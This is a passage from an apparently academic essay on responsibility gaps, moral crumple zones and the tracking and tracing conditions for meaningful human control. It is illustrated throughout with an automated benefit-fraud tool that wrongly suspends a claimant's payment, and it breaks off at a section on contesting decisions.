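The philosopher Robert Sparrow contributed most to the first step. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and an autonomous system can make choices they didn't predict or encourage. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow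 thinks we owe even our enemies, and their grieving relatives, someone who takes responsibility for each death, and that killing without this treats people like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow draws the conclusion in step 5. Matthias believes that society can't do without learning machines and that people often can't supervise them, because the machine is too fast or has better information. He discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because the machine is needed only where no expert is available. So he asks for changes in moral practice and law instead. Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but points out that a version of it comes back whenever the person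 approving relies on information from an AI system, as a fighter pilot does when a display marks another aircraft as hostile. Anyone who uses this argument to defend human control therefore has to show that the person in control would have the knowledge and power that step 2 requires.

The third step is also less secure for benefit tools than for Matthias's lifts. A tool that compares wages with claims may well flag a doubled wage every time, and its programmers could easily have worked that out. Even if the tool learns and nobody can predict its individual flags, an office that has measured its error rate knows that the tool will flag some innocent people. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss such statistics on the ground that they can't rule out a particular error. A driver who knows that his brakes fail one time in ten can't excuse a crash by saying he didn't know which time it would be.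 Similarly, whoever puts a tool into service knowing its error rate is responsible at least for that choice.

### Four kinds of accountability

The accountability argument depends heavily on what it means to "answer" for a decision. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four forms of responsibility that can go missing, and argue that all four can go missing without machine learning. Long before AI, bureaucracies had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

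Culpability is blameworthiness for doing wrong, and it depends on what a person intended, knew or could control. Everyone in the benefit case has an excuse. The official had a hundred files waiting, the programmers built what the ministry had ordered, the manager who bought the tool had seen good test results, and the employer merely made a payroll mistake. Each excuse may be fair, but the suspension was avoidable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that people who find no proper target for their resentment will look for a scapegoat.

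Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's actions to other people, whether or not they intend to blame anyone. When the claimant phones to ask why her money stopped, the official can tell her only that the system flagged her claim. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the similar example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because the software behind it is opaque even to its designers. Lack of time can also cause this problem, since the official would have just as little to say about a perfectly transparent tool's decision if his workload never gave him time to read its output.

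Public accountability is a duty of public bodies and the people who act for them. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe it as a relationship with a forum, such as a parliamentary committee, that can question someone about their conduct, judge it and perhaps impose consequences. Automation takes discretion over how rules apply away from case workers and gives much of it to the programmers who translate legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. Few outsiders see their work, and a private contractor that employs them may refuse to disclose it. Whoever set the threshold for "probable fraud" made policy for every claimant in the system, but a committee might struggle to find out who that was. Claimants in Australia's Robodebt scandal and parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal waited years for answers of this kind.

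Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, and people can fall short of it before anything has gone wrong. Some don't realise they have the duty. The fraud tool's programmers, for example, might believe that unusual paydays are a matter for employers. Others know what they ought to do but lack the skill, time or nerve. The official may believe he should read every file but still click through cases without doing so, because his supervisor counts how many he completes.

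These distinctions raise a problem for the argument. If answering for a decision means taking the blame, the second step is right, since it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither know nor control. But the first step is doubtful, because some harms really are nobody's fault. If answering means explaining the decision and putting it right, the first step is hard to deny, but the second is false. A minister can answer in parliament for a suspended payment that she first heard about that morning. She needs access to the records and the power to restore the payment, and she can have both even if nobody controlled the decision when the tool made it.

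The argument is stronger when it rests on moral accountability. Somebody can reconstruct afterwards why the tool flagged the claim, but an official can give his own reasons for suspending it only if he considered the case and had reasons at the time. If the claimant is owed the reasons of a person who decided, then a person must have decided. The arguments about procedure and dignity address whether she is owed that or only a correct explanation from somebody.

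### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Friedman's survey of the debate, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers by how worried they are. Some doubt that responsibility gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and the rest are concerned but disagree about whether anything could fill them.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies, even in cases that fit none of the old patterns. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, suggest that the two sides partly disagree about what "responsibility" should mean, and that philosophers should treat this as a question of how best to design the concept. They are probably right about much of the literature, but a better concept can only help the claimant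 work out whom to write to, not ensure that this person knows anything about her case.

A more practical way to deny the gap is to point to the institution. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members and can do the same for what autonomous weapons do. A benefit office has a hierarchy too. The team leader set the daily targets, the director approved the tool, and a minister wanted the savings. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* that harm from AI typically leaves an abundance of responsible people. This fits the benefit case much better than a gap does, since at least five people could have prevented the suspension.

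An abundance of responsible people isn't much comfort to the claimant, however. If five people are each partly responsible, each can refer her to the other four, and she may end up no better off than if nobody were responsible. An institution that wants to rely on abundance has to decide in advance who will deal with her and give that person the authority to do so. But this doesn't require a human to review each suspension. If Kiener is right, accountability is mainly a problem of organisation, and human control of individual decisions is one solution among several.

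Other recent work also shifts attention away from the machine. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) finds the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by their names, the first is a lack of knowledge and the second a misplacing of control. The benefit office could give its official the knowledge he lacks by attaching the payslips to each flag, but he would still have no say over the threshold that produces the flags or the target that makes him hurry.

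Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and question whether that is so bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who defended this view in 2016, point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and they think it can accept the same from autonomous machines if the permitted rate of failure is as low as the technology allows and the machines reduce the risk both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this defence, agree that some of these culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, while nobody has settled this for AI, so the proposal assumes what is in dispute. They also fear that a standard like "as low as technologically feasible" would leave a moral question to technical experts. They note that courts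 deciding medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what doctors consider acceptable.

The bridge comparison doesn't excuse the benefit office, because its precautions were poor. Asking for a payslip would have revealed the doubled wage and would have taken almost no effort. The comparison works better for an office that has tested its tool on irregular paydays, lets claimants respond before their money stops, and still makes a rare mistake. In that case, the claimant could reasonably demand an explanation and her arrears, but perhaps not that someone be blamed.

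Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, raises the same question in general form, asking pessimists to say when gaps occur and why they matter. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap, or a calamity, that bothers nobody. That is mostly a point about words. If "gap" already implies that something is wrong, Königs can drop the word and ask why harms without a culprit are worse than other harms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worries about carelessness and compensation are a better answer, but they are instrumental, and a good inspectorate or a compensation fund might address them.

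Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some gaps are even welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that competing moral claims can't all be satisfied, and handing them to a machine may spare people a heavy burden. Deciding which of two patients receives a kidney could be such a choice. Suspending the part-time worker's benefit was not, because there was a right answer and anyone who looked at the payslips would have found it.

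### Volunteers and compensation

If there is a responsibility gap, someone might fill it without controlling anything. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, but propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Nyholm, Lang and a co-author similarly propose that, when opaque AI is used in health care, the people involved should voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes for which they are not, strictly speaking, to blame.

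The director of the benefit office could do this by announcing that she will answer personally for every suspension. Her promise would be a serious alternative to human control, because someone would answer to the claimant even though nobody had controlled the case. But the promise means little unless the director can also restore payments and have the tool changed. And it is fair only because she accepts the risk freely, in a position with power and a salary to match. The same arrangement would be unfair to a junior official who signs for the tool's output because his job requires it.

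Legal scholars and policy-makers have proposed closing the gap by compensating people who are harmed. Under strict liability, whoever operates or sells a system pays for the harm it causes, without anyone having to prove fault. Other proposals include compensation schemes for harm caused by AI and, more unusually, legal personhood for the systems themselves, which the European Parliament raised in a 2017 resolution. In the benefit case, the office would pay the claimant her arrears and perhaps a fixed sum for her trouble, without anyone having to establish who had been careless.

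For many claimants this would be a great improvement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to treating it as the whole solution, which they call "legal solutionism". Knowing who pays doesn't settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next case. Liability also depends on provable harm, so it doesn't cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody, and a rich company can budget for the fines. This last objection is weaker when liability is well designed, since a company that pays for every mistake has a reason to make fewer, often a better one than fear of criticism. It is stronger against a public office, where the taxpayer pays and the person who set the threshold may bear none of the cost. The claimant could also receive full compensation in April, still not know why she was accused, and have her payment stopped again the next time her employer misses a payday.

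### The moral crumple zone

There is also a risk that the wrong person will answer for the harm, rather than nobody. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

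One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed abruptly to pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying them. One pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, as if he had made a mistake. The official French investigation found several causes, including how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

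Rules can produce the same result. American aviation regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while autopilots took over most of the flying. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. A failed handover therefore appears in the record as the pilot's failure, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. She thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because the division of duties already determines who will be blamed, without anyone needing to intend it.

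The person in the crumple zone can be partly at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off in autonomous mode. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and intervene when necessary. Police later said that the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors eventually charged her and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have deserved some blame, but she had not designed the software, disabled the emergency braking or created the job of watching a system that rarely required intervention.

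Elish's cases show that this happens but not how often, and in one of them the press blamed the computer instead of its operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way of knowing, because the display showed that no dose had been delivered. By the time the press blamed the computer, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident makes headlines at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

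Wrongful suspensions, like the overdoses, come to light slowly, which might help the benefit official. But the log shows that he approved this one, and he formally had the power to refuse. When the claimant complains, the office can simply say that an officer reviewed the case and made an error. It can send him on a training course and keep the tool, the threshold and the hundred-file queue as they are. The people who chose that setup never have to explain themselves, and the next month another official approves suspensions under the same conditions.

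Nominal control can therefore be worse for accountability than no control. If the office admitted that the tool decided alone, investigators would have to ask who chose it, who set the threshold and who accepted the error rate. The official's click gives them someone to blame before they reach those questions. That is unfair to him, and it leaves the claimant with an answer from someone who can't explain the decision. But an organisation that removes its reviewers can also avoid accountability by blaming the computer, so full automation is better in this respect only where a named senior person must answer for the tool.

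Spatola (2026) raises the same worry about American government in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary on new federal and state rules. He cites his own research, in which tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time and later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this holds in a benefit office, the office will blame its staff for missing errors that its own tools gradually made them less able to notice.

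Veluwenkamp's earlier article, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), describes meaningful human control as the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. The official's click fails that standard entirely, because it hides the gap without closing it. Even an official who had time to read the file and freedom to overrule the tool could fairly answer only for his own review, and someone above him would have to answer for the tool and its threshold.

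## The tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful control

The benefit official was at his desk when the tool flagged the claim, and his click stopped the payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that neither being present nor causing the outcome is enough for control. Much later work on meaningful human control starts from the two conditions they propose instead.

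Someone in the loop may be able to affect only the less morally important parts of a process, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful, and both were true of the clicking official.

Causing the outcome deliberately isn't enough either. Suppose he had read the file and suspended the payment because he believed the tool had already checked the wages with her employer. He would have meant to stop the payment, but he would have misunderstood what the tool could do. A person may also be unable to react properly, for instance because events move too fast.

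The law makes a similar distinction. Strict liability requires little more than causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that names someone as responsible without giving them these may therefore struggle to enforce the charge.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the debate about free will to explain what control requires. Some philosophers think that people are responsible only if they have a special power to act that escapes ordinary causes. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for an action even if it has causes like any other event. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory because it allows someone to remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine. If responsibility depended on a special human power, delegating a decision might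 always remove that responsibility.

The theory comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who described "guidance control" in 1998. They set two requirements for the process by which a person comes to act, which they call the mechanism.

The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means that if there were strong reasons to act differently, it would lead the person to recognise them and act on them in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs rescuing may know that he should go out and help, but his phobia stops him. The test is how the actual mechanism would operate if the circumstances changed, so it doesn't matter whether the person could have changed them.

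The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method, so they can't blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

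Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single human mind, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the machines through which people act. In the benefit office, the mechanism would consist of the tool, its threshold, the official, his queue and the rules he works under. The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and the requirement of ownership becomes the tracing condition.

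### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the Wimbledon final to make coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. While they are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer returns in time to see Federer win the old match, mistaking it for the live one, and believes he is the champion. The real match later resumes and Federer wins that too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost the real match.

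An office can be right by luck in the same way. If 90 of every 100 flags are correct, an official who approves them all will be right 90 times, but he would have approved the other flags just as readily. For the office to track fraud, two things have to be true:

- If a claimant were committing fraud, the office would suspend her payment.
- If she were not, the office would leave the payment alone, even if something innocent had made her records look odd.

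The office must also respond when the relevant reasons change. If parliament decided that nobody should lose a payment before having a chance to explain, the office would have to start waiting for explanations.

Good test results don't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud tool could similarly learn to flag large deposits because they often accompany fraud. It could score well in tests and still flag someone whose employer paid two months' wages at once.

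The condition requires a system to be responsive enough for its setting, not perfectly responsive. A care robot, for example, should respond more sensitively to signs of distress than a shop robot. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. Similarly, a benefit office could restrict its tool to claimants whose employers reliably report every payday.

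### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. His responsibility traces back to an earlier moment when he had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's past to everyone who designs, deploys or uses a system. They require at least one of these people to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

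The same person needs to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though they intend no misuse. The same could happen in the benefit office if the developers knew the tool misreads irregular paydays but assumed officials would check, while the official knew he would get the blame but trusted the tool.

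Under this condition, people also have duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check in advance, or have others check, whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Designers must make such checks reasonably easy. An official who notices that he can't see the payslips should therefore report it, and if his manager ignores him, much of the responsibility for later mistakes shifts to her.

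### Control without approving each decision

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, have argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep sufficient control if they properly follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control an outcome from a distance, through technology and decisions made well beforehand, but they doubt that existing procedures would be enough. Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Without suitable training, a general might not understand these things or might not feel responsible for what the weapon did.

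So control doesn't require a person to approve each decision, but it does require more than a formal duty to take responsibility. The table applies both conditions to three ways of running the benefit office. In the third, an automatic rule averages a claimant's wages over several months, so that a missed payday followed by a double payment makes no difference. A named team wrote the rule, tests it on unusual cases, studies complaints and can switch it off.

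| Design | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An official clicks through flags | Fails: the payment stops whenever the tool flags the claim, whatever the payslips show | Fails: the developers understand the tool but leave responsibility to the official, who doesn't understand it |
| An official investigates, with time and authority | Can pass: the official finds the missed payday and leaves the payment alone, and would do the same for other innocent explanations | Can pass: the official knows what a flag means and accepts that the decision is his |
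| An automatic rule with owners who understand and monitor it | Can pass: the rule allows for irregular paydays, and its owners correct it when they find a case it misreads | Can pass: the owners know the rule's limits and accept that they must answer for its effects |

The monitored rule can therefore meet both conditions where the clicking official fails, even though no human looks at the claim before the payment stops. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the conditions as necessary but don't claim that they are sufficient, so failing either one shows that the office lacks control, but meeting both doesn't prove that it has control.

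If the rule's owners move to other jobs and nobody learns how it works, it will also fail the tracing condition, even if it runs exactly as before. And it tracks only the innocent explanations that its owners have allowed for. Suppose an employer pays a claimant a colleague's wages by mistake and takes the money back a few months later. An official could ask her about the payment, but the rule would count money that she didn't get to keep. If an error can leave someone unable to pay her rent, the office should probably set a high standard for responsiveness. An automatic rule may meet that standard for ordinary claims but not for unusual ones.

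If accountability requires a person to keep control of serious decisions, the rule's owners may meet that requirement without seeing any claimant's file. But they couldn't give the claimant the reasons of someone who had considered her case.

### Which reasons count

A system can meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control and still do wrong. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly culpable for the attack. By the same logic, a ministry that wanted to save money and didn't care who lost out could keep full control of a tool that suspended anyone with irregular wages.

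Designers who want a system to track reasons must therefore decide whose reasons to consider. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. In their example, quoted by Veluwenkamp (2022), a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, but also because she plans to go home, wants an early night and hopes to do well at work. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action than distant ones. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, uses the same scale, placing a driver's reasons near the machine, and society's values and norms far from it.

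Giving the person nearest a machine more power over it doesn't always increase human control. The nearest reason of the official who clicks is to empty his queue. His supervisor's reason to meet a target is further away, as are parliament's reasons to support low-paid workers and stop fraud. The tool responds perfectly to his clicks, and so to his nearest reason, while the office fails to respond to parliament's reasons. If the tool prevented him from suspending a payment until he had opened the payslips, he would have less power over it, but its use would follow the law more closely.

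Veluwenkamp objects that intentions, plans and values aren't, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. An official who wrongly believes that the tool has checked with the employer has a motivating reason to suspend the payment, but the check can't be a normative reason because it never took place. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's depend on them. An addict who takes a drug responds to motivating reasons, since she acts on her desires and beliefs, but she lacks control because she can't act on the normative reasons to stop.

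On this reading, the callous ministry fails the tracking condition because its tool does not respond to the harm to innocent claimants. This seems the better reading for decisions about people, since a claimant gains little from a machine that carries out somebody's bad intentions. Its drawback is that nobody can say whether a system is under control without first deciding which reasons are good, and people disagree about that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already accepted a version of this problem when they wrote that disputes about values can become disputes about whether a system tracks the *relevant* reasons.

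Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns who is responsible:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
2. According to its defenders, the tracking condition helps to do this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. But if all moral reasons are reasons for everyone, as classical utilitarians believe, there is no set of reasons that belongs to the official and not to the programmer.
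4. So either that view of reasons is false, or tracking can't help to identify who is responsible.

In the benefit case, the official, the director and the programmer all have the same reason to avoid a suspension, because it would leave an innocent woman unable to pay her rent. We can therefore know that the office responds to this reason without knowing which of them should be held responsible if it fails to do so.

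Defenders could deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, but they would be rejecting a widely held view in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but they would lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to use only the tracing condition to decide who is responsible. The tracking condition would then be used to judge whether the office treats claimants properly. Separating these questions helps in practice because an accurate tool that nobody understands needs a different repair from a bad tool whose owner is willing to answer for it.

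### From conditions to working systems

An engineer can't build directly from an instruction to respond to relevant moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties that designers can aim for. One of their two example systems screens job applicants by video. It scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, having learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither side receives an explanation of the scores. The properties are as follows, with the benefit tool as an illustration:

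- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and stays inside it. Designers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what a system ought to do, just as a hammer can injure someone but shouldn't. The benefit office might rule that the tool must not suspend payments to people with irregular paydays.
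- People and machines have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. If "probable fraud" means an unusual pattern of deposits to the tool's developers and a near-certain crime to the official, the property is missing.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. The official shouldn't answer for a threshold that he can't change.
- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible. A log could show who set the threshold and who approved the tool for use, as well as who clicked.

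The first property is harder for an office to achieve than it may seem, because someone has to think of irregular paydays before they cause harm.

Calvert's framework extends the analysis to everyone who can influence a system, from the user and any remote supervisor, through designers and trainers, to regulators and society. Control can improve when users or machines learn from experience, and when people further away deliberately change the design, the training or the rules. Calvert also recommends redundancy, a back-up in case control fails, which he says earlier theory left out. In the benefit office, a second check could hold back any suspension that would leave a claimant without money for rent.

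Calvert's two forms of improvement can work against each other. A tool that keeps learning may become more accurate, but the people who understood it may no longer do so after a few months. The office would then have to update their understanding regularly to keep meeting the tracing condition.

### One phrase, several purposes

A more basic criticism is that the phrase "meaningful human control" is ambiguous. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises Scott Robbins's word-by-word analysis of it. "Meaningful" might describe the person, so that only a trained official will do. It might describe the control, so that clicking a button without thought doesn't count. Or it might refer to the things that people should decide for themselves because they matter in human life.

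These meanings can conflict. Liu and Xu say that in high-risk tasks a person must make the final decision, with AI only in a supporting role. If suspending a benefit counts as high-risk, the monitored rule fails their test, though it can pass Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. An office could truthfully say that its system is under meaningful human control in one sense while the public understood it in another.

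Defenders of tracking and tracing can reply that they are proposing a definition of "meaningful human control" and have stated it clearly enough for others to test. That answers the charge of vagueness, but it doesn't show that the definition captures what everyone who asks for control wants.

*On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) develops this point by listing five purposes that control can serve, each of which may call for a different design. The table shows what each purpose requires and adds how well the monitored rule would meet it.

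| Purpose | What it requires | Would the monitored rule provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Whatever arrangement works best in tests | Yes, if it makes fewer serious mistakes than officials do |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment of responsibility, at any stage from design to use | Yes, through its owners |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts of lethal force, a person as the final link before the harm; perhaps something similar for social services | No, if dignity requires a person to decide |
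| Democratic engagement and consent | People affected understand the system well enough to accept, reject or challenge it | Only if the office publishes the rule and lets claimants challenge it |
| Institutional stability | People trust the institution because somebody appears to be in control | Perhaps less well than the clicking official |

The last row shows why an office should state its purpose in involving a person. If it only wants to reassure the public, it may need only someone to click "approve", and Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason to involve one. Different purposes also require different explanations. Someone concerned with safety may only need to know when not to trust the tool, while someone who will bear responsibility needs enough information to form a justified belief about the case.

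Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could fit all of this into the tracking condition. If dignity gives the claimant a right to a human decision, that right is a relevant moral reason, and an office without a human decision-maker fails to respond to it. This reply is consistent, but it makes the condition less useful. People would have to settle whether dignity requires a human decision before applying the condition, so they couldn't use it to resolve that dispute. Davidovic's advice to state the purpose first is therefore sound even for someone who accepts both conditions. The two conditions fit responsibility best, and they fit safety to the extent that a responsive, well-understood system makes fewer mistakes.

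### Whether learned systems can track reasons

A thermometer tracks temperature because it responds regularly to one thing. Moral reasons are much more varied, and a system that learns from past data finds statistical patterns without anyone writing the reasons into it. One might therefore doubt that such a system tracks reasons at all, no matter how often it gets the right answer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system can meet the tracking condition however it works inside, even if it uses statistical methods, as long as it would respond well enough if the circumstances were different. They also apply the condition to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, so the office using the tool must reliably let innocent people keep their payments, but the tool itself doesn't need to understand why they should.

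The office could test this by giving the tool pairs of records that differ in one important respect. In one record, two wages arrive in March because the employer missed February's payment. In the other, the second wage comes from a job the claimant never declared. If the tool flags both, it has learned to detect deposits. The office could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's bank, and see whether the result changes.

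Such tests can reveal that a tool tracks the wrong thing, but a tool that passes them may still do so, because they cover only the differences somebody thought to include. This is a serious limitation because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Calvert also finds tracking harder to build into a framework than tracing, and leaves designers to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

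The difficulty is smaller in a benefit office than on a battlefield, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 would fail. Payroll and bank records contain many of the facts that matter to a claim, and an office has time to check them. But if an employer mistakenly pays a claimant a colleague's wages, the record looks just like one of undeclared work, and no system can learn the difference from those records alone. To track it, the office must give the claimant a chance to supply information from outside its data, or have an official ask for it.

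## Procedural clarity and the chance to contest

A claimant who received a colleague's wages by mistake can clear herself only if the office gives her a chance to explain. Hearing the other side is one of the oldest requirements of fair procedure. On the usual view, a fair procedure also needs someone who gives reasons, answers questions about them and can change the result. This suggests an argument for human control:

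1. An authority that makes a serious decision against someone owes her reasons, a hearing and a real chance of changing the result.
2. Only a person can give reasons, listen, answer questions and reconsider.
3. So an authority that leaves such decisions to software treats people unfairly, even when the software is right.

Few people would reject the first step, but the second is much less certain. Due process, explanation and the chance to contest don't all need a person to the same extent, so it helps to look at them separately.

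### Due process

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process, which roughly means a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare officials must offer recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Recipients must be able to present their case in person and question the witnesses against them, and whoever decides must be impartial and give reasons.

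The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was weakening these protections. In one of her examples, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Someone who lost benefits because of one of these rules could hardly prepare for a hearing if the notice didn't mention it, and the hearing officer might simply trust the computer. Each incorrect rule also changed policy for everyone it affected, without the publicity and consultation that normally precede a change in regulations. Citron wanted systems to record the rules they apply in each case, agencies to test their software, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output.

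In 2021 Citron returned to the subject with Ryan Calo, and they worried more broadly about whether citizens would keep accepting the authority of agencies that automate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises the failures they catalogued: agencies had cut people off without a clear account of who was eligible, changed policy by adjusting a model instead of consulting the public, and kept records too sparse for a court to examine.

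Due process in this sense protects people against arbitrary power. Much of that protection comes from records, testing and public disclosure, so the benefit claimant needs a person mainly at the hearing. A log showing that the tool flags any month in which deposits are more than 50% higher than declared wages would help her more than talking to an official who has never seen that rule.

### Explanation

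In "The Right to Explanation", the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have this right because they need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. A claimant who knows the rules can use them to plan, and if she knows how the office applied them to her, she can hold it to account.

An accurate explanation can still be useless to someone who wants to contest a decision. "The system identified a discrepancy" doesn't tell the claimant what to dispute. If she learns that the office treats unusually large deposits as a sign of fraud and that two deposits in March triggered the flag, she knows to send her payslips. She could also object that the rule is unfair to people whose employers pay late.

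In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of what makes an explanation useful. An Austrian customer could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the Court held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer. The Court added that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and that showing how different personal data would have changed the result may help.

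Software can easily produce that last kind of explanation by rerunning the case with one figure changed. A human reviewer can't necessarily do better. Abiri distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by commercial secrecy, and an official without access to the model can't remove either. Where nobody can explain an individual result, Abiri suggests that offices publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters in plain language and give people a predictable way to get their case reviewed.

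### The chance to contest

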